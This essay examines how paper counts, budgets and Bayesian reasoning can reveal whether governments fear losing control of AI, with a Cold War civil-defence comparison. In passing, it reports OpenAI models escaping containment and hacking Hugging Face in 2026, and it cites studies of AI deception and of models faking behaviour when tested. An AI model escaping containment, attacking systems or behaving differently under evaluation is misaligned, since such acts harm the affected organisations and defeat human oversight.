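The Emerging Technology Observatory put safety at about 2% of the world's AI research in each of its first two releases, and its current data imply about 3%. It counts 459,932 Chinese articles on AI of all kinds from 2019 to 2024, or 25% of the total, and 261,681 American ones, or 14%. The total is therefore about 1.85 million articles, and the 56,000 on safety make up 3.0% of them. Some of the increase may come from the changes to the corpus, but safety research was also growing faster than AI research in general.

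Silva found a much higher share at the ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of those accepted in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, out of 69,290 papers across the six years. A language model helped to sort the papers by title and abstract, and each paper could have only one main subject. Silva's definition of safety covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Discrimination falls under ethics instead, and the robustness of ordinary systems has a category of its own. (Silva criticises the field for drawing the boundary this way, because it leaves racial harm outside safety.)

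The narrower definition produces a larger share because the two counts use different denominators. The Emerging Technology Observatory divides by everything published about AI, including nearly 200,000 articles on its use in medicine, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Silva divides by papers at conferences where researchers develop AI methods, and safety is much more prominent there. Safety can therefore be 3% of AI research by one count and 6% by the other, and neither figure is of much use without its denominator.

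### The specialisation index

The specialisation index shows whether a country's AI researchers work on safety more or less than the world average. If a country has *s* safety papers out of *a* AI papers, and the world has *S* out of *A*, the index is

(*s*/*a*) ÷ (*S*/*A*)

An index of 1 means that safety has the same share of the country's AI research as it does worldwide, and an index of 2 means that the share is twice as large. Both numbers should come from one dataset, because different definitions of AI would change the result for no good reason. The Observatory's data for 2019 to 2024 give these values:

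| | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety's share | Index | Index, highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| World | About 56,000 | About 1.85 million | 3.0% | 1 | 1 |

Under the broad definition, American AI researchers are thus about three times as likely as Chinese ones to be writing about safety. Comparing the two countries directly is more reliable than using either index alone, because the comparison doesn't depend on the world totals or on how many articles lack a country. Leaving out papers published only in Chinese lowers China's count of safety papers and its count of all AI papers, so it distorts China's index only if the share about safety differs between those papers and the ones the Observatory covers.

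The change of method also affected the index. The Observatory's first release credited the United States with 40% of safety articles, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* credited it with 18% of all AI articles, for an index of 2.2. China had 12% and 25%, for an index of 0.5. Semafor, a news site that had early access to the first figures, reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones, close to the current shares of 4.5% and 1.5%. Someone who followed only the index from one release to the next, however, would think American researchers were losing interest in safety.

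In the current release, the relative gap between the American and Chinese shares of AI research devoted to safety is narrowing. Chinese safety research grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 while Chinese AI research grew by 119%, so safety's share slightly more than doubled. The American share rose by about a quarter. If growth was steady, safety went from 0.9% to 1.9% of Chinese AI articles and from 4.0% to 5.0% of American ones. An American AI paper was more than four times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety in 2019, and about two and a half times as likely in 2024.

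China's low index may reflect its other AI research more than any neglect of safety. Chinese researchers publish a lot on applied AI and computer vision. The State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's electricity network, has 1,834 AI articles, more than Meta. Each article on predicting electricity demand slightly lowers China's index, though it is unrelated to concern about losing control of AI.

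Comparing similar institutions removes part of this effect. Safety makes up 4.1% of Tsinghua's AI articles, close to the American national average. Among highly cited articles, the share is 3.7% at Tsinghua, 4.2% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 4.3% at Stanford. The difference is larger between technology companies. Safety makes up about 7% of Microsoft's and Meta's AI articles and 9% of IBM's, compared with 3% at Alibaba, 4% at Baidu and 5% at Tencent. The shares at all three Chinese companies are still well above China's national average.

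### Whose concern a paper reflects

The Observatory would count a paper on deceptive AI from a Chinese university the same way whether a ministry wanted the research, a company needed it, a professor found the problem interesting, or a student hoped it would lead to a job.

Britain's figures show how little a paper count may reflect a government's priorities. Even before its latest funding increase, the British safety institute was due to get about eight times as much public money as the American one, yet safety makes up a smaller share of AI research in Britain than in the United States. This is partly because the papers date from 2019 to 2024 and the British institute began only in 2023. But the United States had no comparable public programme in those years either, so its lead in safety papers must have come mainly from universities, companies and their funders.

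Researchers often acknowledge their funders in papers, which leaves a partial record of who paid. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used these acknowledgements to study papers at top AI conferences. It found that 61% of papers had recorded funding, and large technology companies funded about 10%. In machine learning, the field closest to most safety research, public and non-profit organisations funded 36% of papers, while 53% had no recorded funding.

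If safety papers followed the same pattern, acknowledgements would not show who funded more than half of them, though someone must have paid the authors' salaries. The 36% also combines public bodies with charities, which is a serious problem here because government grants and private donations are evidence about different people's beliefs. A study that separated public from charitable funding for safety papers in each country would be more useful for judging governments than another count of authors.

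The distinction matters most in the United States, where charities have paid for much of the work on loss of control and some of the counting of papers. According to Semafor, the Observatory's parent centre at Georgetown received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent supporter of AI safety. The Observatory's definition of safety still covers much more than the dangers that most concern such donors, and its finding that safety was only 2% of AI research was useful to anyone who wanted to fund more of it.

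Companies account for a fairly small share of the published work. Six of the ten companies with the most safety articles are American, and their combined output equals about 11% of the American total. Three are Chinese, and their output equals 5% of the Chinese total. Companies play a larger part in research on generative AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that safety and reliability made up 20% of companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 14% of universities' papers. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, which help them sell a product as well as control it.

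Counts of published papers also miss research that companies do not publish. Semafor noted that OpenAI was not a major contributor in the Observatory's first count, although its chief executive said safety took up more and more of the company's attention. A company might publish less as it becomes more worried or more secretive.

Chinese professors on state salaries may also choose a subject because researchers abroad are working on it. Labenz found that many recent Chinese papers closely resembled Western ones. *DeceptionBench*, for example, resembled work by Apollo Research, and *Evaluation Faking*, like research at Anthropic, addressed the possibility that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers everywhere follow subjects that attract attention, so such papers could appear in Beijing a few months after similar ones in London or San Francisco even if the Chinese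 government weren't afraid.

A safety paper also doesn't show that its author expects a catastrophe. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely each thought an AI disaster was. The professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did. An engineer who doesn't believe a model could ever escape human control may still study how to stop it from deceiving people, because deception makes it unreliable.

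The Observatory's corpus labels many organisations as universities, companies, non-profits or government, so it could in principle be used to count papers by government researchers separately. Even these papers would be an uncertain guide to official thinking, because a government body's share of safety papers also depends on what else it uses AI to study. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with institutes in almost every branch of science, has 494 safety articles out of 25,877 on AI, or 1.9%. That is less than half of Tsinghua's share, but it probably reflects the academy's use of AI in fields from materials to the climate more than any official's view of the danger.

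## Safety as a share of all AI spending

The American safety institute's $10 million a year is 18% of what Congress gives its parent agency for AI. It is also about 0.17% of federal AI contracts and grants, and 0.0035% of private AI investment in the United States. The largest of these percentages is about 5,000 times the smallest, so the choice of comparison can make the American government look careful or careless.

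Comparing safety spending with the size of a country's economy is still useful. Singapore gives its institute nearly as much as the United States gives its own, with an economy about a fiftieth of the size, and totals alone would hide that. The share of AI spending that goes to safety can also suggest how worried a government is, but only if the same officials control both safety spending and total AI spending, and both figures cover the same period and the same kind of spending. Under those conditions, a government that spends a tenth of its AI money on safety looks more worried than one that spends a thousandth, whatever the size of either country.

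### How the ranking changes

*Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, counts government spending on AI in the United States and Europe. The table takes private investment from the previous year's AI Index, which put the 2024 totals at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Its safety figures are the British institute's planned budget for 2025–26, the American center's for fiscal year 2026, and the rough minimum for Chinese university groups.

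| Safety money compared with | Year of comparison figure | UK ($93 million) | US ($10 million) | China (at least $1.4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI contracts | 2024 | 20% | 1.2% | Unknown |
| Government AI contracts and grants | 2024 | Unknown | 0.17% | Unknown |
| Private AI investment | 2024 | 2.1% | 0.009% | At least 0.015% |
| GDP, per $1 million | 2025 | $23 | $0.32 | At least $0.07 |
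| Population, per person | 2025 | $1.34 | $0.03 | At least $0.001 |

Britain ranks first on every measure, but its lead over the United States varies widely. The British institute has about 9 times as much money as the American one in total, 46 times as much per person, 70 times as much relative to GDP and more than 200 times as much relative to private investment. Using Britain's estimated £50 million for 2024–25, which better matches the 2024 figures, would lower the British percentages by a little over a quarter but would not change the ranking.

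Relative to GDP, the American center gets more than four times the Chinese minimum, but relative to private investment it gets less, because American companies attract so much more capital. Neither comparison is reliable, because the Chinese figure is a minimum for broad safety research at universities, while the American one covers a single institute. If all visible American spending reached $60 million, the top of its estimated range, the United States would be ahead of the Chinese minimum relative to private investment too. Private investment also leaves out state-backed funds, which matter more in China.

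### $10 million against $285.9 billion

The most striking ratio uses the latest investment figure. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and

$10,000,000 ÷ $285,900,000,000 ≈ 0.000035, or 0.0035%

The center therefore gets one dollar for every $28,590 that investors put into AI. The same budget equals 0.0092% of 2024 investment. The ratio fell by more than 60% in a year because investors put more money into AI, without any official deciding to care less about safety. To keep the ratio level, Congress would have had to raise the center's budget to about $26 million. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 would nearly triple the budget, but if investment stayed at its 2025 level, this would only roughly restore the 2024 ratio.

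Safety's share of all AI spending is a flawed measure of a government's concern because the state chooses how much to spend on safety, while total AI spending depends mostly on companies' success. Britain's 2.1% looks impressive partly because British AI companies raise comparatively little money, and the share would rise if those companies moved abroad.

Private investment is more useful for judging whether public testing is keeping up with the industry. A country with twenty times as much AI development probably has more to test, and the American center is very small relative to private investment in the country. But national investment is a poor measure of the British institute's workload, since many of the models it tests are American.

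### Matching the periods

Safety spending as a share of government AI spending is a better measure of a government's priorities, because officials control both amounts. Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion in American federal AI contracts, grants and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024. The center's $10 million is 0.05% of that total, but this compares one year of safety spending with twelve years of AI spending.

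The institute had at most $10 million in 2024, which is at most 0.17% of that year's $5.86 billion in federal AI spending. Visible safety spending of $60 million would be about 1%. Dividing the institute's $10 million by the twelve-year average of $1.7 billion gives 0.6%, which overstates its current share because federal AI spending grew from about $80 million in 2013 to $5.86 billion in 2024.

Much of the $5.86 billion has little to do with building advanced AI. The health department and its research agencies provided 42% of the grants in 2024, and the Pentagon accounted for 74% of the contracts and similar agreements. If Congress doubled the money for finding tumours with AI, the safety share would fall even if safety spending stayed the same.

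The British figures are harder to use. Stanford HAI found $454.4 million in British AI contracts for 2024 but had no systematic data on grants, which make up most of the American total. Many European and British contracts also record the most that a public body may spend, while the American data record actual commitments. For these reasons, Stanford HAI presents the two sets of results separately. Comparing Britain's 20% with America's 0.17% would make Britain look about 120 times as committed. Comparing only contracts reduces that to about 17 times, and the different recording methods account for some of the remaining gap.

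None of these percentages is strictly a share, either, because the denominator counts contracts and grants, which exclude most of an institute's staff budget. A true share can be calculated for Britain, where the institute's £240 million was 12% of the £2 billion that the government set aside in 2025 for its AI action plan. That is probably the best single estimate of the priority British ministers gave to AI safety that year, though the £2 billion leaves out much of what other departments spend on AI. No similar share can be calculated for China, because outsiders know neither the safety budget nor the total.

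### What charities and companies pay

In 2026, one American charity is on course to commit about a hundred times the federal center's budget. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone.

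These are commitments, so they need the same corrections as government announcements. The more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, covers two years, and the $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. The charity will therefore spend less in 2026 than it has committed.

Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit set up in June 2026 to do alignment research. Resolution announced that $108 million of the $160 million reported in headlines is a base grant, some of which it will pass on to other researchers, and that the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. It didn't say how long the grant would last. If the base grant lasts three years, it comes to $36 million a year, more than three times the American center's budget and possibly more than the British institute spends on loss of control.

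Companies probably spend more on AI safety than charities do, but they publish very little about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a partial exception. It estimates that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels.

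Other figures that Gan takes from Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion to dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Paying customers used at most 27% of its computing in the first half of the year, and the rest went to research, internal use and free users. If research took between half and 73% of the spending, 6% of that would be $170–240 million a quarter, or roughly $0.7–1 billion a year. One week may not be typical, and Anthropic's definition of safety may be broad. The estimate also leaves out salaries, which could add a great deal. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training leading models, so the 6% doesn't measure its total effort.

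Chinese companies provide even less information. A senior executive at Ant Group, a financial technology company, said in 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff working on its large models dealt with ethics. *The State of AI Safety in China* calls the claim difficult to verify, though it notes that Ant employees led the writing of an international standard on security testing.

| Source of safety money | Period | Dollars a year |
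|---|---|---|
| American center | Fiscal year 2026 | $10 million |
| British institute | 2025–26 | $93 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million committed |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion committed (forecast) |
| Anthropic, computing only | Mid-2026 rate | $0.7–1 billion (estimate) |

The charity's 2026 commitments and Anthropic's computing add up to about $2 billion, still less than 1% of American private AI investment in 2025.

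### Whether private safety work should count for the state

The first difficulty in adding this private money to the American total is deciding which of it is American. Resolution drew part of its founding team from the British institute's alignment team, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. The British state had paid those researchers to build up a programme, and an American charity is now paying for the next stage. OpenAI, an American company, has also contributed to the British institute's Alignment Project.

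The stronger reason not to give a state credit for private spending is that donors and companies make their own decisions, so a donor's fear of AI is not evidence that the government shares it. Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution, and nothing in Resolution's account suggests that any government was involved.

A government has less reason to fund research that others already pay for, so marking the state down would also be a mistake. This reasoning holds only where companies and charities do the research the government would otherwise have funded, and often they don't. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted companies' safety papers by topic and found nine on safety evaluations, two on designing systems to be safe and none on the safety of multiple AI agents working together, which were involved in the 2026 incidents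 at OpenAI. The review suggests that other funders could support different research from the companies'. A government that was worried about loss of control and knew about these gaps would have a reason to fill them, however much companies spent on other topics.

The fairest treatment is to record private spending separately and credit the state only for the part it caused. Spending that results from a law requiring developers to test their models would count. So would spending prompted by a tax credit, which costs the treasury money even though the work appears in a company's accounts. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed tax credits for safety and governance work in an unofficial draft AI law. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed in a White House accord to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. The American government deserves some credit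 for that, although Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of computing for safety research.

### One third, or a tenth

Several groups of scientists have proposed a minimum share. The best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper came out a week before the Bletchley summit. Its authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to Insurance Journal (2023). One of them was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Ya-Qin Zhang, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao, also at Chinese institutions, signed the paper too.

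Bengio and colleagues argued that funding for AI safety should be comparable to funding for making AI more capable. More computing power alone wouldn't solve the problems they listed, such as supervising systems that can produce convincing falsehoods. Few researchers had worked on many of these problems, so extra money might achieve a lot. They also thought that preparing too early would do far less harm than being unprepared. They did not calculate the one-third target from these arguments. Their list also includes bias and defences against misuse, so a funder could meet the target while spending little on loss of control.

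IDAIS (2023), a statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, made a similar demand that October. It asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". It gave the risk of AI systems escaping human control as one reason.

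According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, some prominent Chinese figures supported lower minimums, between 10% and 20% of companies' staff or funding. They were Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI; Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had also signed the paper that recommended a third. Such minimums had hardly been discussed in China before then.

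No government appears to have adopted any of these minimums. In the United States, a third of federal AI spending in 2024 would have been nearly $2 billion, or 195 times the center's budget, and a tenth would have been $586 million. Britain gave the institute 12% of the action plan's money, exceeding the 10% minimum, apparently without aiming to. A third of that plan would have been about £167 million a year, well above the £90–100 million that the institute probably has now.

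Companies don't appear to have met the higher figure either. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but disbanded the team responsible within a year. Anthropic's 6% of computing power is less than a fifth of the share the scientists asked for, although their target was for budgets.

### Does a fixed share make sense?

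A critic could fairly object that the one-third share isn't based on what safety research can achieve. The formula for an ideal safety budget doesn't include the size of the AI budget. If a government doubled its AI budget by spending more on AI for hospitals, a fixed share would require it to double its safety spending, even if the danger hadn't changed. If safety research were nearly useless, the right share would be zero.

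A minimum share would also encourage ministries to relabel existing projects as safety research, and even those that didn't would have trouble hiring. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising safety projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own growth. But its annual commitments are growing about sixfold in two years, so the field can evidently absorb much more money than governments now provide.

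Funders have to decide how much to spend on safety research before anyone knows how effective it will be, and a rough rule may then do nearly as well as a precise one. Gan tested this with a model in which a regulator chooses from a list of fixed ways to divide an AI company's computing among research, safety and customers, without knowing which of 13 versions of how safety research works is true. In the ten versions where safety research didn't also make AI more capable, the regulator's choice left the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the best result available from the list. In the other three, the gap was as large as 5.9 points in the main scenario, because a regulator who knew that safety work was also advancing AI could have given it a larger share.

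The result supports having a fixed share but not any particular number. In Gan's main scenario, the best fixed share for safety is 14.8% of all computing, including what customers use. The share would be larger if the regulator were willing to take more service from customers. None of the 13 versions assumes that safety research is almost useless, which is the case the critic worries about most.

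Keeping the share fixed also makes safety spending less effective. The best fixed share lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.7%, while Gan's plan to do most of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, with no greater loss of service to customers. Under that plan, safety's share starts above a third and falls to 5% as AI becomes more capable. On these assumptions, the scientists' figure of one third is closer to the right share for the early months than for the whole period.

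Any such rule would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector can see how much computing a company uses more easily than whether a project is making a model safer or more capable. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a later statement from the same series of meetings, avoids this problem by proposing that developers be required to show their national authorities that their systems won't cross agreed red lines. A company would then have to spend whatever that took, which might be 3% of its research budget or 60%.

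## How far the figures should change an estimate of a government's belief

When a government raises its AI safety budget, outsiders should usually become only a little more confident that it fears losing control of AI, because governments without that fear also raise such budgets. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of an observation if the government is worried, divided by the probability of the same observation if the government isn't.

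### Updating an estimate

Call a government worried if the officials who control its money think that losing control of AI is likely enough to justify giving up something substantial to prevent it. Belief really comes in degrees, but two categories are enough to show the method. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds that the government is worried by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × *P*(observation if worried) ÷ *P*(observation if unworried)

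All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. An observer starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that a government is worried. The government then raises its safety budget, which a worried government would do with probability 0.8 and an unworried one with probability 0.5. The observer's new estimate is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 41%

Suppose the government does something much more drastic and stops its own companies from releasing their best models until the models pass a test of whether they can evade human control. The probability of this might be only 0.3 even for a worried government, but it would be far lower for an unworried one, say 0.03. The estimate rises to 0.09 ÷ 0.111, or 81%.

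| Observation | Probability if worried | Probability if unworried | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety budget rises | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 41% |
| The safety budget doesn't rise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15% |
| The government holds back models | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 81% |
| The government doesn't hold back models | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 24% |

A drastic act is strong evidence that a government is worried, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because most worried governments wouldn't go that far. A budget increase is weak evidence of worry, whereas a flat budget is strong evidence against it, because on these numbers a worried government would very probably have raised its budget. A flat budget therefore halves the estimated probability that the government is worried.

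The results depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. If an unworried government had a 0.1 chance of holding back models, perhaps because it wanted to protect a state-owned company from competition, the 81% would fall to 56%. If it had a 0.7 chance of raising the budget, the 41% would fall to 33%. The observer therefore has to consider carefully why a government that doesn't fear losing control of AI might act as though it did.

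### Why unworried governments spend and worried ones don't

Suppose a government that isn't worried about loss of control has a 10% chance of raising its safety budget for prestige, 10% to help its AI industry, 10% because a minister has taken up the subject, 5% to reassure a rival and 25% because it fears misuse. None of these reasons is very likely alone, but if the chances are independent, the government has a 48% chance of raising the budget for at least one of them, which is roughly the 0.5 in the example.

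An observer can sometimes check for these other motives. Prestige is more plausible if the money arrives just before a summit. A minister's project often shrinks when the minister leaves, but the British institute has kept going through more than one change of prime minister. Industrial policy tends to show in how officials describe the money. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a British minister defending part of the October package: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Avoiding that reliance would be a reason to build British AI even if nobody feared losing control of AI.

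A desire to reassure other countries is a harder motive to detect, because the spending is meant to influence observers. A government might fund visible safety research to look like a responsible partner if it wanted access to foreign technology or a rival's signature on an agreement. In practice, the most common difficulty is distinguishing fear of misuse from fear of loss of control, since the same institutes usually study both and seldom publish what they spend on each.

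Low spending is weaker evidence of indifference because a worried government may rely on companies, regulate instead of funding research, keep its work secret or doubt that research would help. If the chance that a worried government raises its budget is therefore 0.6 rather than 0.8, a budget increase raises the estimate from 30% to only 34%, and a flat budget lowers it to 26% instead of 15%.

American reliance on companies became easier to see in September 2026, when OpenAI committed $1 billion to protecting essential services from cyberattacks, starting in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) says the company will offer AI tools, training and technical help. The pledge is a hundred times the American center's annual budget. An official worried about AI-enabled attacks could reasonably decide that public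 money was needed elsewhere, but the pledge gives the government little reason to spend less on research into keeping AI systems under control, because the money is for defending networks.

### The American dispute over Soviet civil defence

In the 1970s, American officials tried to work out from the Soviet Union's shelters and evacuation plans whether its leaders thought they could survive a nuclear war. The officials disagreed for years, even though they had far more evidence, including from satellites and spies, than anyone has about what governments believe about AI safety.

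Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, wrote in his 1976 annual report that the importance of the civil defence programme to the Soviets was "indicated not only by the resources they have been willing to incur" but also by their choice of a deputy defence minister to run it. Senator William Proxmire read out the passage at a hearing that April and asked whether the Soviet interest in civil defence came from a willingness to fight a nuclear war or from a fear that American strength made one unavoidable (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War*, 1976). Either belief would lead a government to build shelters, so spending on them does not show which one it holds.

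Proxmire also asked why, if the Soviet lead mattered so much, the administration wanted to cut America's own civil defence budget by about 25%. One witness, the former defence official Paul Nitze, thought a more active American programme would be the cheapest and quickest remedy, but that neither the public nor Congress would support one. Nitze was worried even though his country spent little, and an observer in Moscow might have misread the low spending as a sign that the American government didn't believe its own warnings.

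#### From roubles to dollars

That October, the head of the Pentagon's civil preparedness agency said the Soviets were spending more than $1 billion a year, ten times as much as the United States, according to NZPA's *Big budget for Soviet shelters*. Two years later the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) gave a figure of about $2 billion for 1976. The CIA couldn't estimate the whole cost, so it counted only pay for full-time staff, the running of military civil defence units, and the building of blast shelters. These cost the Soviets 400 million roubles, less than 1% of their estimated defence spending.

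The $2 billion was what the same staff, units and shelters would have cost in the United States. American wages were much higher, so the conversion inflated the parts of the programme that used the most labour. The CIA put staff costs at about 40% of the rouble total and 70% of the dollar total, which works out to nearly $9 for a rouble of pay and about $2.50 for a rouble of everything else.

| What the CIA counted | Roubles | Dollars | Dollars per rouble |
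|---|---|---|---|
| Public training, 1969 | About 100 million | Up to 1.2 billion | Up to 12 |
| Three elements, 1976 | 400 million | 2 billion | 5 |
| of which staff | 160 million | 1.4 billion | 8.75 |
| of which everything else | 240 million | 0.6 billion | 2.50 |
| Four elements, 1984 | 470 million | 4.5 billion | 9.60 |

The first row comes from the CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* (1969). Soviet citizens had to attend the training without pay, so it was cheap for the state, while an American programme might have had to pay the trainees. The last row comes from the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), which described the spending as steady. Between 1976 and 1984 the dollar figure more than doubled, while the rouble figure rose by less than a fifth, and part of that rise came from a fourth element the CIA had added. Anyone who relied on the dollar figure would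 have thought that Soviet leaders were preparing much harder for war.

The CIA warned in 1978 that the dollar figure showed the size of the programme but not the burden on the Soviet economy. The burden is the right measure for inferring what leaders believed, because it shows what they gave up. A CIA memo from the same year expressed concern that the press would headline the $2 billion and ignore the rest of the strategic balance.

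#### What each side inferred

In July 1977, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes published an article called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". That October he told students that most of the Carter administration wrongly accepted the theory of mutual destruction (Gadecki, 1977, *U.S. Defense*). People who agreed with him saw the shelters as part of a plan to win such a war.

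The CIA was more cautious. It thought the Soviets almost certainly believed that civil defence improved their chances of survival, but that they couldn't be confident in how much protection it gave. It based this judgement on a simulated American retaliatory attack. Soviet casualties would be well over 100 million with only a few hours' warning, but might fall to the low tens of millions if there were a week or more to evacuate the cities. The CIA concluded that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

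Experts disagreed about how well Soviet civil defence would work, as experts now disagree about AI safety research. A study by the aircraft maker Boeing estimated that if city dwellers walked for a day and dug simple shelters, an attack would kill about 4% of the Soviet population. The US arms control agency replied that American forces could aim at the evacuees and kill 70 to 85 million people. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress, set out both estimates and said that nobody knew how Soviet leaders rated the programme.

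The most useful evidence may have been the measures the Soviets hadn't taken. Their plans called for spreading industry across the country, but the CIA found that they kept building new factories beside old ones and filling the open spaces at fuel depots with more storage tanks. It also found no evidence that they had practised evacuating a large city. Dispersing industry and rehearsing an evacuation would each have been expensive or disruptive, and a leadership that seriously expected to fight and recover would have had more reason to do both.

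How far evidence should change an estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. Suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that Soviet leaders believed they could win a war or merely feared one. If leaders who believed they could win had a 90% chance of building shelters, and leaders who merely feared a war had an 80% chance, the shelters would raise the estimate that they believed they could win only from 50% to 53%. If the chances of dispersing industry were 40% and 10% respectively, the failure to disperse it would then lower the estimate from 53% to 43%. These numbers are invented, but the lack of a programme to disperse factories could easily outweigh thousands of shelters as evidence.

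#### What the later evidence showed

A Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officials and officers as the Cold War ended, and completed its study in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. According to the interviews, a Soviet defence ministry study in 1968 had found that the country couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Under the official ideology, survival was possible, but nobody in the leadership believed it. At an exercise in 1972, after a briefing that predicted 80 million Soviet deaths, Leonid Brezhnev reportedly trembled when officers asked him to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that it was only an exercise.

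Burr and Savranskaya say this evidence contradicts Pipes. It also answers Proxmire's question fairly well. Nearly all of the interviewees had thought that the United States was preparing to strike first, so fear explains the shelters better than confidence.

The interviews have weaknesses. People remember selectively, and officials who had lost the Cold War had a reason to present themselves as cautious. But several former American officials interviewed for the same study also said that the Soviets hadn't seen nuclear war as winnable.

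The study offered another explanation for Soviet military spending that has little to do with beliefs about war. The arms industry had so much influence that it supplied more weapons than the armed forces requested, and its managers resisted cuts to missile production to protect jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't entirely convinced. The historian Edward Geist took a similar view of civil defence in *Armageddon Insurance*, arguing that both superpowers' nuclear policies came out of struggles between institutions that pursued their own narrow interests. A safety institute, a cybersecurity agency and a science ministry can also compete for money, and one may win because its director has the best connections.

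### Budgets after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to an experiment, because every government learned of it at about the same time. If the news made a government more afraid of losing control of AI, its next safety budget might reflect that.

Britain made the clearest change. Its October package included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, and Hürriyet Daily News linked the announcement to the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But the government's statement named "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and only the last of these could easily include an AI system that nobody was directing. Biology played no part in the break-in, yet *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the largest item, £165 million, was for biosecurity.

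The cyber money is harder to interpret, because the break-in was itself a cyberattack. Officials would want better network defences whether they saw it as a loss of control or as a hack that was ordinary except for who carried it out. The £130 million for cyber defence is therefore almost no evidence of which view British officials took. The Institute's £120 million is better evidence, though the Institute also studies misuse. If the increase is 1.6 times as likely from a worried government as from an unworried one, which is an illustrative figure, someone who thought there was a 60% chance that the British government was worried should now think the chance is about 71%.

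In the United States, the first public response was that the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). A day earlier, the government had pledged $5 billion to use AI in scientific research, even though the president's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Officials had presumably settled the pledge before they knew much about the break-in, but it does show that the government could find money for AI when it wanted to.

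The American center's budget was still about $10 million in November. This is weak evidence of indifference, because Congress hadn't passed a full budget for the year. Suppose a worried American government had only a 20% chance of raising the center's budget by then, and an unworried one had a 10% chance. The flat budget would lower the estimated chance that the government was worried only from 30% to 28%. Research also wasn't the only remedy needed after the incident. Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, that the incident had exposed deep flaws in the companies' security and in the way the government regulates AI. A government that agreed might write new rules and leave the research budget alone.

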